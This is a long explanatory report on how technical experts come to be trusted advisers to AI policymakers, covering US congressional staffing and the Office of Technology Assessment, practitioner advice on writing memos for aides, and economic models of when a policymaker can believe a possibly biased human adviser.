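# How technical experts become trusted advisers to AI policymakers

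## What a trusted adviser is and why AI policymakers seek one

Legislators, ministers and officials who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) rarely have technical training, so they depend on people who do. Most experts who speak to a policymaker do so only once or twice, by testifying at a hearing, answering a consultation or giving a briefing. In this report, a trusted adviser is an expert whom a policymaker repeatedly chooses to consult, and whose word the policymaker acts on without checking all of it. "Policymaker" includes the staff of legislators and ministers, because an aide is often the person who contacts the expert.

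The clause about not checking matters most, because an aide who could verify for herself how a chip works or what a safety test measures would have little need of an adviser. An aide who cannot check has to decide whether to believe the adviser. Scholars of trust usually divide that judgement into three parts. Competence means the adviser knows the subject. Integrity means the adviser tells the truth, even when it is inconvenient, and keeps to decent rules. Benevolence means the adviser wants the policymaker to succeed at what she is trying to do.

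A person can have some of these qualities and lack others. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, gives the example of Nvidia in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Nvidia employs plenty of people who understand chips, but it also earns its revenue from the sales that chip rules restrict. A congressional aide can consider the company's engineers fully competent and still discount what they say about export controls. An old campaign colleague may be loyal and honest but no help on chips. Benevolence does not require agreement. An expert who thinks a bill is mistaken can still show its sponsor, in good faith, how it would work and where it would fail.

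### Kinds of adviser

Some advisers work inside government. In the US Congress, the closest to hand for a legislator are personal staff, who work in the legislator's own office and usually cover several subjects each. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen 2023) puts their number at about 15 per House office, with roughly eight in Washington and the rest in the member's district. Committee staff work for a legislative committee and usually specialise in its subject. Congress created the professional committee staff in 1946 to keep up with an executive branch that had grown through the New Deal and the Second World War. The 1946 law told committees to hire experts for their fitness and without regard to party, according to *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart 2026). In 1970 Congress built partisan hiring into the system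 by reserving a share of the posts for the minority party.

Government departments and regulators employ their own scientists and engineers, and the UK's AI Security Institute is a prominent example. Ministers in many parliamentary systems also bring in a few personal advisers, who tend to arrive and leave with the minister.

Other advisers work outside government, as academics, think-tank researchers or company experts. Relying on outside experts is awkward in AI because many of the people who understand the technology best work for the firms with the largest stake in its regulation, at salaries that no legislature can match. Fellows fall between the two groups, since they work in a public office for a fixed term but an outside body often pays them.

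An adviser's standing can also be formal or informal. A formal adviser holds a named post or a seat on a panel, and the public can usually find out who sits there. Informal consultation happens over a phone call or a coffee, with no title and often no record. For example, Hammond says that congressional staff come to him with the basic problem that "my boss wants to do something on AI" and no further direction. Hearings and written submissions fall between the two, because they are official and mostly public but confer no lasting role. A formal appointment ensures that the expert is heard, but nobody has to act on what she says. Informal consultation comes closer to the definition of trust above, because the policymaker chose to ask the expert and is free not to ask again.

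### Why Congress is short of expertise

Congress needs technical advice more than most legislatures do. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that civil servants do much of the policy development in a parliamentary system, while in the American system Congress has to write the laws. It now does this with far fewer specialists than it once had.

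House committees employed 1,947 people in 1994 and 1,258 in 1995, a fall of 35 per cent. The number never recovered, and in 2023 it was 1,170, a little over half of the 1992 peak of 2,233. Republican candidates in the 1994 election had signed the *Contract with America*, a list of promised reforms that included cutting committee staff by a third. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, carried out that cut through the rules the House adopted on the opening day of the new Congress.

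Petersen compiled the figures for the Congressional Research Service (Congress's own research agency) from House telephone directories, because no House source authoritatively tracks how many people work there. The directories omit some people, keep others after they have left, and list a few twice. A difference of a few dozen between two years therefore means little, but a drop of 689 from one directory to the next is too large to dismiss.

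It would be natural to suppose that the personal offices took up the slack. Their total did edge up, from 6,556 in 1977 to 6,680 in 2023, but the growth came in the districts, where staff mainly serve constituents. The average office had 9.5 people in Washington in 1977 and 8.4 in 2023. Add the Washington-based personal staff to the committee staff and the House had about 6,060 such people in 1977 against about 4,880 in 2023, roughly a fifth fewer. (The earlier figure rests partly on a sample of 45 offices, and both include people who answer the phones or handle the press.)

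Lenhart, who worked in Congress as a technologist and aide from 2020 to 2023, gives an example of well-staffed committee work. Over 16 months, a House subcommittee investigated competition in digital markets. It received nearly 1.3 million documents, interviewed more than 240 market participants and others, and gathered submissions from 60 antitrust experts. When the chief executives of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook testified in July 2020, the precision of the questions caught them off guard. She contrasts this with "investigations" that amount to a letter, a press release and a hearing staged for social media, which she blames on thin staffing. She is arguing for hiring more staff, and headcount is at best a rough proxy for knowledge, since the committees of 1994 had few machine-learning specialists. But her example does show that outside experts' submissions are useful only to a committee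 whose staff have time to read them.

### The Office of Technology Assessment and its successor

Until 1995 Congress also had its own technical adviser. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006), later ended the office's funding. The OTA produced about 750 reports. Committee heads requested them, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The requesting committee got the full report, and every member of Congress could read a summary. The work ranged from quick responses to deep analyses that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

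Staff scientists supplied the knowledge, and the balanced board gave members of each party a reason to believe that the other party had not skewed the result. A lone outside expert cannot easily offer that assurance.

The office cost $22m a year when it closed, about $45m in today's money. Opponents argued partly that closing it would save money and partly that it duplicated work done elsewhere. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an account from the time, the Senate Republican Policy Committee thought the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of its duties. The same account notes that critics had raised very similar concerns when Congress first debated creating the office, in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues that industry filled the gap, and notes that six of the largest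 technology companies now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Moran writes for a campaigning group, and the ratio does not show that the lobbyists came because the OTA closed. But it gives some idea of who is available to answer questions when Congress has nobody in-house to ask.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken on part of the OTA's work, starting with pilot assessments in 2002. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020) counts 16 GAO technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, about one a year. The OTA had averaged more than 30 reports a year, counting reports of all kinds. In 2019, at Congress's direction, the GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team with 49 analysts and a plan to reach 140. The team now has more than 100 staff. Kosar calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement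 for the OTA.

Congress has considered going further. In 2018 it ordered an outside review of its science advice, and the reviewers recommended strengthening the two existing agencies and adding an office for a congressional science and technology adviser. They did not recommend a new OTA, but this was not a rejection of the idea. According to the same Congressional Research Service report, they never evaluated one, reasoning that Congress was already building up the GAO. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's who has argued for a revival, thinks an equivalent today would cost closer to $100m a year and would have to suit a Congress in which committees matter less than they used to.

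### Britain, Germany and Canada

Germany kept its parliamentary equivalent of the OTA, so, as Transformer reports, its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched. It is hard to produce a study that quickly without a standing body, because the experts need to be in place before the question arises.

Britain has focused on the executive. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs fellowships that place people from industry in the public sector for a year, after which they return to their employers. The government has also exempted the AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can compete for technical staff. Both measures address the salary problem that Congress has left alone, though a fellow who will return to her company in a year raises the same question about interests as Nvidia's engineers do. Canada relies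 on a formal panel of about a dozen experts who regularly advise policymakers on AI. A panel is cheap and quick to set up, but because it meets only at intervals, it can't work alongside an official who is redrafting a clause. According to Transformer, the foreign record is mixed.

### Demand in 2026 and the change of majority

The number of state AI bills shows how fast the need for advice has grown. Transformer counts 1,346 in 2026, across 48 states. The National Conference of State Legislatures had logged over 800 in 44 states and the District of Columbia by 20 March, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, gives more than 1,500 in 45 states. Engine reports more bills than Transformer but in fewer states, so the two must define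 an AI bill differently.

Following one tracker is a safer way to see the trend. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* shows fewer than 200 bills in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. MultiState's broad definition of the subject includes facial recognition, driverless cars and committees to study AI, and it warns that under 15 per cent of state bills on any subject become law. But Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found 109 laws enacted in 29 states by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date a year earlier.

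The number of bills is probably the better measure of the need for advice, since somebody has to draft each one and somebody else has to work out what it would do, whether or not it passes. But different bills can raise the same technical questions. Brennen notes that most of the 14 laws on companion chatbots that states had enacted by July built on two earlier ones from California and New York. Other laws raise harder questions. The trade association CCIA (2026) reports that Illinois passed a law requiring independent audits of certain developers of the most advanced models. A legislator who votes on such a law needs to know what an auditor could examine inside an AI company, and very few people can tell her.

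The November 2026 election has unsettled existing relationships in Washington. Democrats won both chambers, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported, and take over in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The majority party hires most committee staff, and the House had some 1,170 of them at the last count, so hundreds of posts there will probably pass from Republican to Democratic appointees. An expert whose standing rested on a few Republican committee aides may find them gone, or working in a smaller minority office. Newly hired Democratic aides will need experts to call. Hammond already saw a shortage of technical talent in Congress, "especially on the right", and losing committee posts is unlikely to help Republicans there.

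The kind of advice in demand may also change. President Trump keeps his veto, so most bills will need his support, but investigations will not. Incoming chairs have promised inquiries into AI companies, chip exports and data centres, and for these, committees need someone who knows which documents to request. It is unclear who will lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, has declined to rule out a special House AI panel, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

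In November, House Democrats and Republicans launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a voluntary group of more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, they plan to find out why by consulting their own contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. The quality of this informal advice will depend on whom they know. The obvious alternative is to hire more committee staff, but Lenhart found no plan to rebuild committee staffing in Jeffries's letter to colleagues about his priorities.

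## How practitioners say advisers earn requests and answer them

In September 2023 a machine-learning student asked on an online forum how someone with technical training could move into AI policy. One option the student listed was becoming a trusted scientific adviser to decision makers in Washington or London, but the student said they didn't know what that involved or how anyone got there. Someone who works in policy replied anonymously.

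According to the policy worker, such advisers usually start in a relevant job. It may be a policy fellowship, research on technical questions that matter to policy, or a technical job with no policy in it at all. From there they gradually earn a reputation as a helpful expert. They do this by becoming one of the people who know most about a narrow but important question, by accepting chances to advise, and by being pleasant and keeping confidences. The policy worker had only a handful of examples to go on, and said so. Still, the reply makes claims definite enough for evidence to contradict:

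1. The experts whom policymakers consult repeatedly held a relevant job before the requests began.
2. In a young field, a newcomer can become a leading expert on a narrow question in a few years. The policy worker's examples were high-skilled immigration and compute governance (policy that works through the chips and data centres behind AI), where nobody has decades of experience.
3. Chances to advise are common for people who have had a policy job or have a strong network.
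4. Policymakers go back to experts who are pleasant and discreet.
5. An adviser in the United States does not need to be a US citizen.

The first claim is fairly easy to test against career records, but the fourth is much harder because a policymaker who stops calling an expert rarely explains why.

### Who gives this advice

Most published advice on becoming an adviser comes from people who succeeded at it or from organisations that want more people to try. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that steers people towards careers it considers high-impact, repeats much of the anonymous reply in its guide *The US AI policy landscape*, then points readers to fellowships, a job board and its own career advisers. Kaptchuk (2018) bases *Mastering the Congressional Meeting* on a summer in Senator Ron Wyden's office. TechCongress, which placed him there and recruits new fellows every year, published the piece.

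The advice may still be right, but someone who spent three years on a narrow question, answered every email politely and never got a second call has little reason to write a guide. If the people who failed had the same habits as the people who succeeded, the habits did not make the difference, and the successful people would have no way of knowing. The 2023 policy worker is also anonymous, so nobody can check how many advisers they knew or whether those advisers all came from one circle of friends.

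I would be a mistake to treat all of it alike, though.

80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* passes on a warning from several experts that much research on AI governance may prove useless. The warning deserves more weight because it runs against 80,000 Hours' interest in making research careers sound worthwhile. American University's *Recommended Practices for Science Communication with Policymakers* also deserves more weight because it draws on a wider base of evidence, including interviews with 22 members of Congress and 20 staff and a random-sample survey of over 600 scientists. But the researchers asked people which practices worked in their own experience, which is weaker evidence than measuring the practices' effects.

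### Where the accounts disagree

The anonymous policy worker recommended a narrow specialism but conceded that some trusted advisers are generalists. 80,000 Hours warns people early in their careers against "tunnel vision" on AI. It recommends a job that teaches them how policymaking works and whom to know, even a congressional internship where they spend much of the day answering the phone. But it suggests that readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years focus on AI sooner.

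The two pieces of advice probably suit different jobs. Staff inside a legislature have to cover whatever comes up. Sheril Kirshenbaum, a fisheries biologist who joined a Senate office, writes in *"R&D" Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* (2025) that her colleagues labelled her a "science person" and gave her everything from clean energy to toxic waste sites. An outside expert has no such duty. Aides can ask a colleague or search the web when they have a general question, so they need an outsider for questions that nobody nearby can answer.

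Kirshenbaum also raises the most serious problem with the 2023 account. She interviewed 30 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and legislative assistants, and none would call a scientist first with a science question. They turned first to party leaders, colleagues in other offices and industry lobbyists. Nearly all ranked guidance from party leadership, committee staff and lobbyists above expertise from universities, think tanks and nonprofits. If that is typical, a reputation for expertise matters less than the policy worker supposed.

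But an office may still consult a scientist after calling someone else first. One legislative director told Kirshenbaum that the office often relies on friends of friends. An expert whom a committee aide trusts can therefore reach offices that have never heard of her. This fits the policy worker's third claim, about networks, better than the second. Working in the field does not seem to be enough to gain these contacts. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an account of approaching congressional offices cold, reports that most of the people in AI governance whom the writer asked had never spoken to a congressional staffer.

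Practitioners also disagree about how a stranger should begin. Kaptchuk says that visitors in most meetings don't ask for anything specific, and his first example of a request that is too vague is an offer to be "a resource to you". Yet that is more or less what a trusted adviser is, and Anna Lenhart, the former congressional technologist, used nearly the same words about her next job when she left Congress in 2023. After her three years there, people already knew what she could help with. A stranger who makes the same offer gives the aide nothing to act on. Kaptchuk suggests that strangers start with a small, self-contained request that will reflect well on the legislator, and build from there.

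The policy worker's point about citizenship holds for outside advice but less well for government jobs. 80,000 Hours notes that most White House roles require a security clearance, which only US citizens can get. A foreign expert can explain chips to a Senate aide but can't join a discussion of classified intelligence about who is buying them.

Insiders and outsiders also differ in party loyalty. According to 80,000 Hours, congressional staff almost always choose a party and stay with it. Outside experts can talk to both, but many don't. Staff from both parties complained to Kirshenbaum that scientists mostly visit Democratic offices, and she noticed the same habit among her own visitors in the Senate.

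### Handling a request

When the aides told Samuel Hammond only that their boss wanted to "do something on AI", their request was still too vague for anyone to answer. In a hypothetical case, one of them sends the same message to an engineer who tests AI models. Practitioners have given advice on most of the steps in this case.

The engineer starts by asking what the legislator has to decide, by when, and who will read the answer. The request for "something on AI" turns out to be about whether to support a bill requiring independent audits of AI developers. A committee will vote on it on Thursday, so the engineer has three days to answer. Without asking, the engineer might have spent those days on a survey of AI risks that nobody had time to read. Kaptchuk recommends letting the aide lead the conversation if she wants to, because her questions show what the office cares about.

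The engineer next writes a short memo. The legislator will probably never meet the engineer because, as Kaptchuk explains, an aide usually takes the meeting and relays the gist. The memo therefore has to make sense when someone else retells it in two minutes, so the engineer puts the answer first and explains any unavoidable technical terms. Congressional offices use memos so heavily that TechCongress included memo writing in the orientation for its 2026 fellows.

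In this case the bill would give auditors "access to the model". An auditor who can only type questions into a finished model can measure how it behaves, but she can't see what data the company trained it on or whether a manager overruled an internal warning. The engineer writes in the memo that the bill would achieve less than its sponsor hopes unless it defines access.

The engineer then drafts a definition. Kaptchuk advises anyone who dislikes a paragraph in a bill to suggest wording that would fix it, because otherwise the aide has to find a solution herself, with less time and less knowledge. An expert who sends only general concerns is also competing with lobbyists, who, according to Lenhart, commonly influence legislation heavily and sometimes write it.

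The memo should also separate what the engineer knows from what she thinks, because the aide may have no way to tell them apart. For example, it is a fact that an auditor cannot read training records through a chat window, but whether the public benefit of deeper audits justifies their cost is a judgement that the engineer's politics may influence. Lenhart told Justin Hendrix in *An Exit Interview with a Hill Staffer* (2023) that lobbyists sometimes exaggerate the harm a provision would do, and that aides do not always have time to research whether an argument is sound.

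A good memo also includes the best case against its own advice. Kevin Kosar told Transformer that legislators benefit from a broker who can help them understand "what they're not being told". The aide will hear the developers' objections from their lobbyists anyway, and she will trust the engineer more if she has already read them in the memo.

On Wednesday the aide asks what an audit would cost a company with 50 employees. The engineer doesn't know. Kaptchuk advises saying so and offering to find out rather than making an educated guess, because one bad figure can end an expert's credibility with an office, even if the mistake was honest. The engineer could also refer the aide to someone who has run such audits, which would get the aide a better answer and introduce the auditor to the office. If offices find experts through friends of friends, many advisers must get their first call through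 referrals like this.

After the vote, the engineer sends the cost figures she promised and offers to look at the amended text. She does not tell her colleagues which office asked. The scientists who most influenced Kirshenbaum's interviewees were often those who had stayed in touch over time, rather than the famous ones. A former White House adviser on AI gave a similar account to Statecraft, a newsletter and podcast about how government works. He had expected to need a grander title but found that nobody cared. He said it helped to "be the guy people want to have in the room" and to visit the agencies he worked with most.

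Little of this advice is specific to AI. William Wells's 1992 handbook for scientists and engineers has 17 "cardinal rules", which include preparing well in advance and using the staff's time effectively, according to *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress* in Issues in Science and Technology. Because this advice has lasted so long, it is probably sound, but plenty of experts also know it, so following it may do little to distinguish any one of them.

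### Public testimony and the antitrust inquiry

Public testimony has different requirements from private advice. In written testimony to the House Oversight Committee, Hammond (2023) defended special attention to the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. His footnotes cite a research paper, a forecasting website and his own newsletter, which anyone can check, and an opponent can quote the testimony back to him years later. A private adviser can think aloud and change her mind within days, but nobody outside the office can correct her if she is wrong.

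A panel also lets legislators compare experts, whose views can differ in ways an aide would miss by phoning only one of them. At a meeting on AI described by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, one participant asked whether any panelist thought the AI race might lead humanity to destroy itself. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI would "kill us". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its lead in AI if Congress failed to act on national security.

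The inquiry into digital markets that Lenhart worked on used experts in a third way. The House Judiciary Committee's *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020) records that on 13 March 2020 the committee wrote to several dozen antitrust experts, identified on a bipartisan basis. It asked them whether the laws against monopolies and the laws on mergers were adequate, and whether the enforcement agencies had the money, powers and oversight they needed. Sixty experts answered, in 38 submissions, and the staff published the report that October.

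Unlike the engineer who received the aide's vague message, the inquiry's experts did not have to work out what the committee wanted. They had time to write at length, and the staff had months to compare their answers. But each expert was only one of sixty, and the staff decided what to do with the answers.

The inquiry depended on private conversations too. Some businesses refused to give evidence because they feared the technology companies would retaliate, and the subcommittee set up a form for anonymous submissions. One anonymous source sent thumb drives to the committee's office. The staff and members also held 12 briefings and roundtables in Washington and four in Boulder, Colorado. The guests included former regulators, academics and technology executives.

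Lenhart had the most sustained advisory role. The report lists nine subcommittee staff, mostly lawyers, and only she has the title of technologist. She told Hendrix that she had arrived on a TechCongress fellowship expecting to work on automated decision systems. She then realised that much of the conduct under investigation ran on such systems, including how Amazon placed its own products and how Google auctioned advertising space. She studied cloud computing and web browsers, and read company documents late into the night. Her case supports the policy worker's claim about starting in a relevant job, but gives weaker support to the claim about narrow expertise, since she learned much of the subject after she arrived.

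The inquiry was accused of bias despite its careful evidence. ProMarket (2020), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, compared the report with studies by competition authorities abroad and found that its core chapters read more like an indictment than independent fact-finding. The committee had consulted experts from across the political spectrum, but the majority's staff wrote the conclusions. An expert who gives evidence to such an inquiry may see it used to support a case she would not have made.

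### Policy windows

The inquiry led to several bills, but Congress passed very little of what the investigators had hoped for. Lenhart told Hendrix that she was devastated. She thinks a technology bill needs finished text, committed legislators in the right posts, support from party leaders and the executive branch, and what she calls a catalysing event.

80,000 Hours calls these openings policy windows, which are periods when a crisis, a discovery or even a single article suddenly makes action possible. Congress passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, his 1906 novel about the meatpacking industry. It passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. People can't become experts in six weeks, so when Covid-19 arrived, officials turned to those who had worked on biosecurity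 for years.

Lenhart gives two examples of policy windows that closed before bills were ready. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, but Congress had no well-developed privacy bill ready. In 2021 a whistleblower leaked Facebook's internal documents, but legislators had not yet written the main bills on transparency and children's online safety. By the time they had, attention had moved on.

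While working on a bill to give researchers access to social media data, she also asked public-interest groups for help and found that many had never considered how to reconcile access with privacy and constitutional rights. An expert who had already spent a year on that problem would have had very little competition as an adviser.

The favourite success story among AI researchers is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. According to 80,000 Hours, its researchers began studying AI export controls, data protection and cybersecurity in 2019, when few policymakers were interested, so they were ready when policymakers wanted advice. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, went on to advise the president on technology and national security. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*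 describes the same events as a possible conflict of interest, because a major investor in the AI company Anthropic had funded a nonprofit with ties to Matheny and the staff he brought in.

In both versions, early work led to influence. But people chose CSET as an example after it had succeeded, so it does not show how many groups prepared for opportunities that never came. This is the main risk of a narrow specialism, since the expert has to pick a question years before learning whether anyone will ask it.

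Preparation can also fail after the opportunity arrives. By 2022 Congress had a comprehensive privacy bill, which a House committee approved almost unanimously, but it did not become law.

Experts can prepare for elections more easily than for scandals because they know the date in advance. An expert on data centres can now list the documents worth requesting from an operator for the inquiries planned for 2027, before the new committee staff are hired.

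## Theories of why a policymaker would believe an expert

Practitioners' advice to reply promptly and write clear memos helps the expert, but it doesn't explain why an aide who cannot check her claims should believe her. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied this problem as a game between someone who has information and someone who has to act on it. Political scientists have mostly asked whom legislators listen to and what they get in return.

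### Why a biased expert stays vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a single conversation in which an expert knows a fact that a decision maker does not. Economists call this cheap talk because the expert can say anything without penalty and the decision maker cannot verify it.

Suppose a legislator has to set the budget of a new AI testing office, between nothing and $100m. The right figure depends on technical facts that only the expert knows, and at first the legislator thinks every figure is equally likely. Her loss grows with the square of her error, so missing by $20m is four times as bad as missing by $10m. The expert also dislikes error, but the expert's ideal budget is always $5m above the legislator's. Both know this.

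If the right figure is $40m and the legislator believes whatever the expert says, the expert will say $45m. The legislator will expect this and subtract $5m, so the expert will say $50m, the legislator will subtract $10m, and so on. A precise figure is never believable, because the expert can always gain by raising it slightly.

A vaguer statement can be believable. Suppose the expert says only "low", "medium" or "high", and the legislator funds the midpoint of the range each word covers. The expert can now exaggerate only by a whole step, which usually overshoots what she wants. She has no reason to choose the wrong word if, when her figure falls exactly on the border between two ranges, she is indifferent between their words. Her ideal budget in that case, the border plus her bias, must lie halfway between the two midpoints.

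Write b for the bias as a share of the whole scale (here 0.05), and t₁, t₂ and t₃ for three neighbouring borders. The condition at the middle border is

t₂ + b = ½ [(t₁ + t₂)/2 + (t₂ + t₃)/2],

which rearranges to

t₃ − t₂ = (t₂ − t₁) + 4b.

So each range is longer than the one below it by 4b. If N ranges fill the scale, N times the length of the first range, plus 2N(N − 1)b, must equal 1. The first range must have a length above zero, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. When b = 0.05, 2N(N − 1)b is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the legislator can believe at most three messages. The borders between the three ranges are at 0.133 and 0.467 of the scale.

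The table gives the most informative outcome for three sizes of bias. The typical miss is the square root of the average squared error.

| Expert's bias | Believable messages | Borders | Typical miss if the legislator interprets the message | Miss if she adopts the expert's ideal figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5m (b = 0.05) | 3 | $13.3m and $46.7m | $12.6m | $5m |
| $10m (b = 0.10) | 2 | $30m | $17.6m | $10m |
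| $25m (b = 0.25) | None that inform | None | $28.9m | $25m |

An expert's advice is most precise when it goes against her own leaning. In the first row, "high" covers more than half the scale, so an expert who is known to favour spending tells the legislator little by asking for a lot of it. If she says "low", she narrows the answer to a range of about $13m.

The last column gives a reason to act on an adviser's word without checking all of it. In all three rows, the legislator would do better to adopt the expert's ideal figure than to second-guess a vague message. But she has to commit to doing so in advance, because once the expert honestly reports an ideal of $45m, she will want to cut it to $40m, and an expert who expects the cut will inflate the figure. A legislator who has no time to revise what she is told may come close to making this commitment unintentionally.

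Even an expert and a legislator with identical interests can fail to communicate. Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) explains that there is always an outcome in which the listener ignores the speaker, who then has no reason to say anything meaningful. A stranger is in roughly this position when an office never opens their emails. The basic theory does not determine which of the possible outcomes two people will reach.

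The survey also describes a partial solution by Chakraborty and Harbaugh. An expert who wants more money for every programme can't credibly say how much any one of them needs, but under certain conditions she can credibly say which of two needs it more, because wanting more for both gives her no reason to favour either.

The model's exact numbers depend on the unrealistic assumptions that policymakers know an expert's bias precisely and that their aides calculate borders. The broader result, that closer interests allow more information to pass, holds in a wider class of cases. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof of the main theorem and supplies a correct proof, so the theorem stands. On this theory, an expert gains trust when her interests move closer to the policymaker's and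 loses it when she acquires a new stake, such as a job at a chip company, even if she knows as much as before and is just as honest.

### Reputation and the hidden opponent

Most influential advisers speak to the same policymaker more than once, and the policymaker may not know what the adviser wants. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models such a relationship. The adviser may be a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the opposite of what the policymaker wants. The policymaker learns after each decision whether the advice was right, and so can identify an enemy who lies.

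An enemy therefore has good reason to behave like a friend for a while. She gives accurate advice and builds up credibility until a question arises on which one deception is worth more to her than all the influence she would lose. Then she lies. (An adviser tempted to leak a confidence faces a similar choice.)

Good advice should raise a policymaker's trust in an adviser's motives only if an enemy might have lied. Suppose a policymaker thinks a new adviser is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy. On a trivial question, an enemy would also tell the truth, so an accurate answer doesn't change the odds. On a question where an enemy would lie half the time, an accurate answer raises the chance that the adviser is a friend from one half to two thirds. Kaptchuk's advice to begin with a small request may still be good, since it lets an expert show competence and manners, but it reveals very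 little about her motives.

Sobel assumed that the friend always tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, dropped that assumption and found that even an unbiased adviser may have a reason to mislead.

In Morris's model, the policymaker worries that an expert may be biased in one particular direction. For example, an aide deciding whether to loosen a rule on AI audits might suspect that some experts secretly work for industry. Those experts always want the rule loosened. An independent expert wants what the aide wants, but her evidence supports the right decision only three times in four. The aide starts out 80 per cent sure that the expert advising her is independent.

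Suppose an aide thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an expert is independent and reports honestly, and a 20 per cent chance that she is captured and always recommends loosening a rule. She is in fact independent, she recommends loosening, and events prove her right. The aide should still trust her less than before. When loosening is the right policy, an independent expert recommends it three times in four and a captured one always does, so the chance that she is independent falls from 80 to 75 per cent (0.8 × 0.75 / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.75). If events had proved her wrong, it would have fallen to 50 per cent. If she had recommended keeping the rule strict, it would have risen to 100 per cent whether she was right or wrong, because a captured expert never recommends that.

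An expert who expects to advise the aide for years may therefore recommend the strict rule even when her own evidence points against it. She does this so that the aide will believe her next year, when she may have something more important to say, rather than out of vanity. Morris gives the example of a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to look soft on communism.

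This strategy defeats itself if it goes far enough. The more often independent experts recommend the strict rule regardless of the evidence, the less the aide learns from hearing it, and an expert then loses even less by recommending it falsely. Morris proves that when future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the adviser conveys nothing about the present one. The damage therefore falls on the less important decisions.

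Keeping track of reputations can still benefit a policymaker, because biased advisers moderate their advice to protect their standing, and over time the policymaker learns which advisers are biased. Morris finds that these benefits may or may not outweigh the lost candour.

The result depends on the aide suspecting bias in one direction. Morris points out that if the aide is equally worried about bias in either direction, experts can still be honest in his two-message model, although with more messages to choose from they would tend to pick ones near the middle. Both kinds of suspicion exist in AI policy. One office may wonder whether an expert favors industry, and another whether she exaggerates the dangers to justify regulation. The same expert could have a reason to slant her advice differently in each.

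Sobel and Morris also assume that the policymaker eventually finds out what was true. Most bills never pass, so nobody learns whether the expert predicted their effects correctly. An adviser who predicts that an audit law would drive away small companies may keep her reputation for years without anyone testing the prediction.

### Help for allies

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is strange if they are trying to change minds or buy votes. Their campaign contributions are also very small. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) cites an estimate that farm groups swayed votes on the 1985 farm bill by giving an extra $180, an amount almost anyone could afford.

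Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists mainly help allied legislators do more of what they already want to do. A legislator cares about several issues, has to work to make progress on any of them, and never has enough staff time. A lobbyist specialises, and can supply policy analysis, news of which colleagues are wavering, and simple labour such as drafting a speech.

Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends 20 of them on AI. If an expert does ten hours of its AI work for free and the office keeps its priorities in the same proportions, it now has the equivalent of 110 hours and spends 22 on AI. The expert's help adds only two hours of work on AI, and the other eight go to the legislator's other priorities, such as farm prices. In an office that spends 60 of its 100 hours on AI, the same help adds six hours. An expert who wants results will therefore help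 her strongest allies, even though they need the least persuading.

The office usually has to contribute something as well. If an expert offers an idea for an amendment, an aide must drop other work to develop it and find supporters. Hall and Deardorff compare the expert's help to a matching grant because it rewards the office for shifting its own time to the expert's issue.

In this theory, trust follows almost automatically from shared aims. An expert has no reason to deceive a legislator who shares her aims, and a group's past testimony and press releases usually make its aims plain. Hall and Deardorff add that lying can ruin a lobbyist. The theory also explains why offices seek out think tanks that have neither money nor voters to offer. It fits what Kirshenbaum heard from congressional aides, who turned to party colleagues and lobbyists before scientists. Under this theory, an office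 would stop relying on an expert when her aims and the legislator's diverged, or when she took up more of the office's time than she saved.

The theory explains less well how lobbyists deal with undecided legislators. It predicts that lobbyists will seldom approach them, since the help might be wasted. Hall and Deardorff expect attempts at persuasion mainly when a legislator's preferences are weak, a public vote is likely and its outcome is uncertain. But the legislators whose aides came to Hammond needed help forming a view, and many others may need the same help on a new subject.

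Hall and Deardorff's strongest critics are concerned about who can afford to help legislators. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes the journalist Matt Yglesias on law professor Lawrence Lessig's version of this objection. In Lessig's account, legislators arrive in Washington with several passions, find that help is available for some of them, and drift towards the ones that moneyed interests share. He considers this process corrupt even though nobody takes a bribe.

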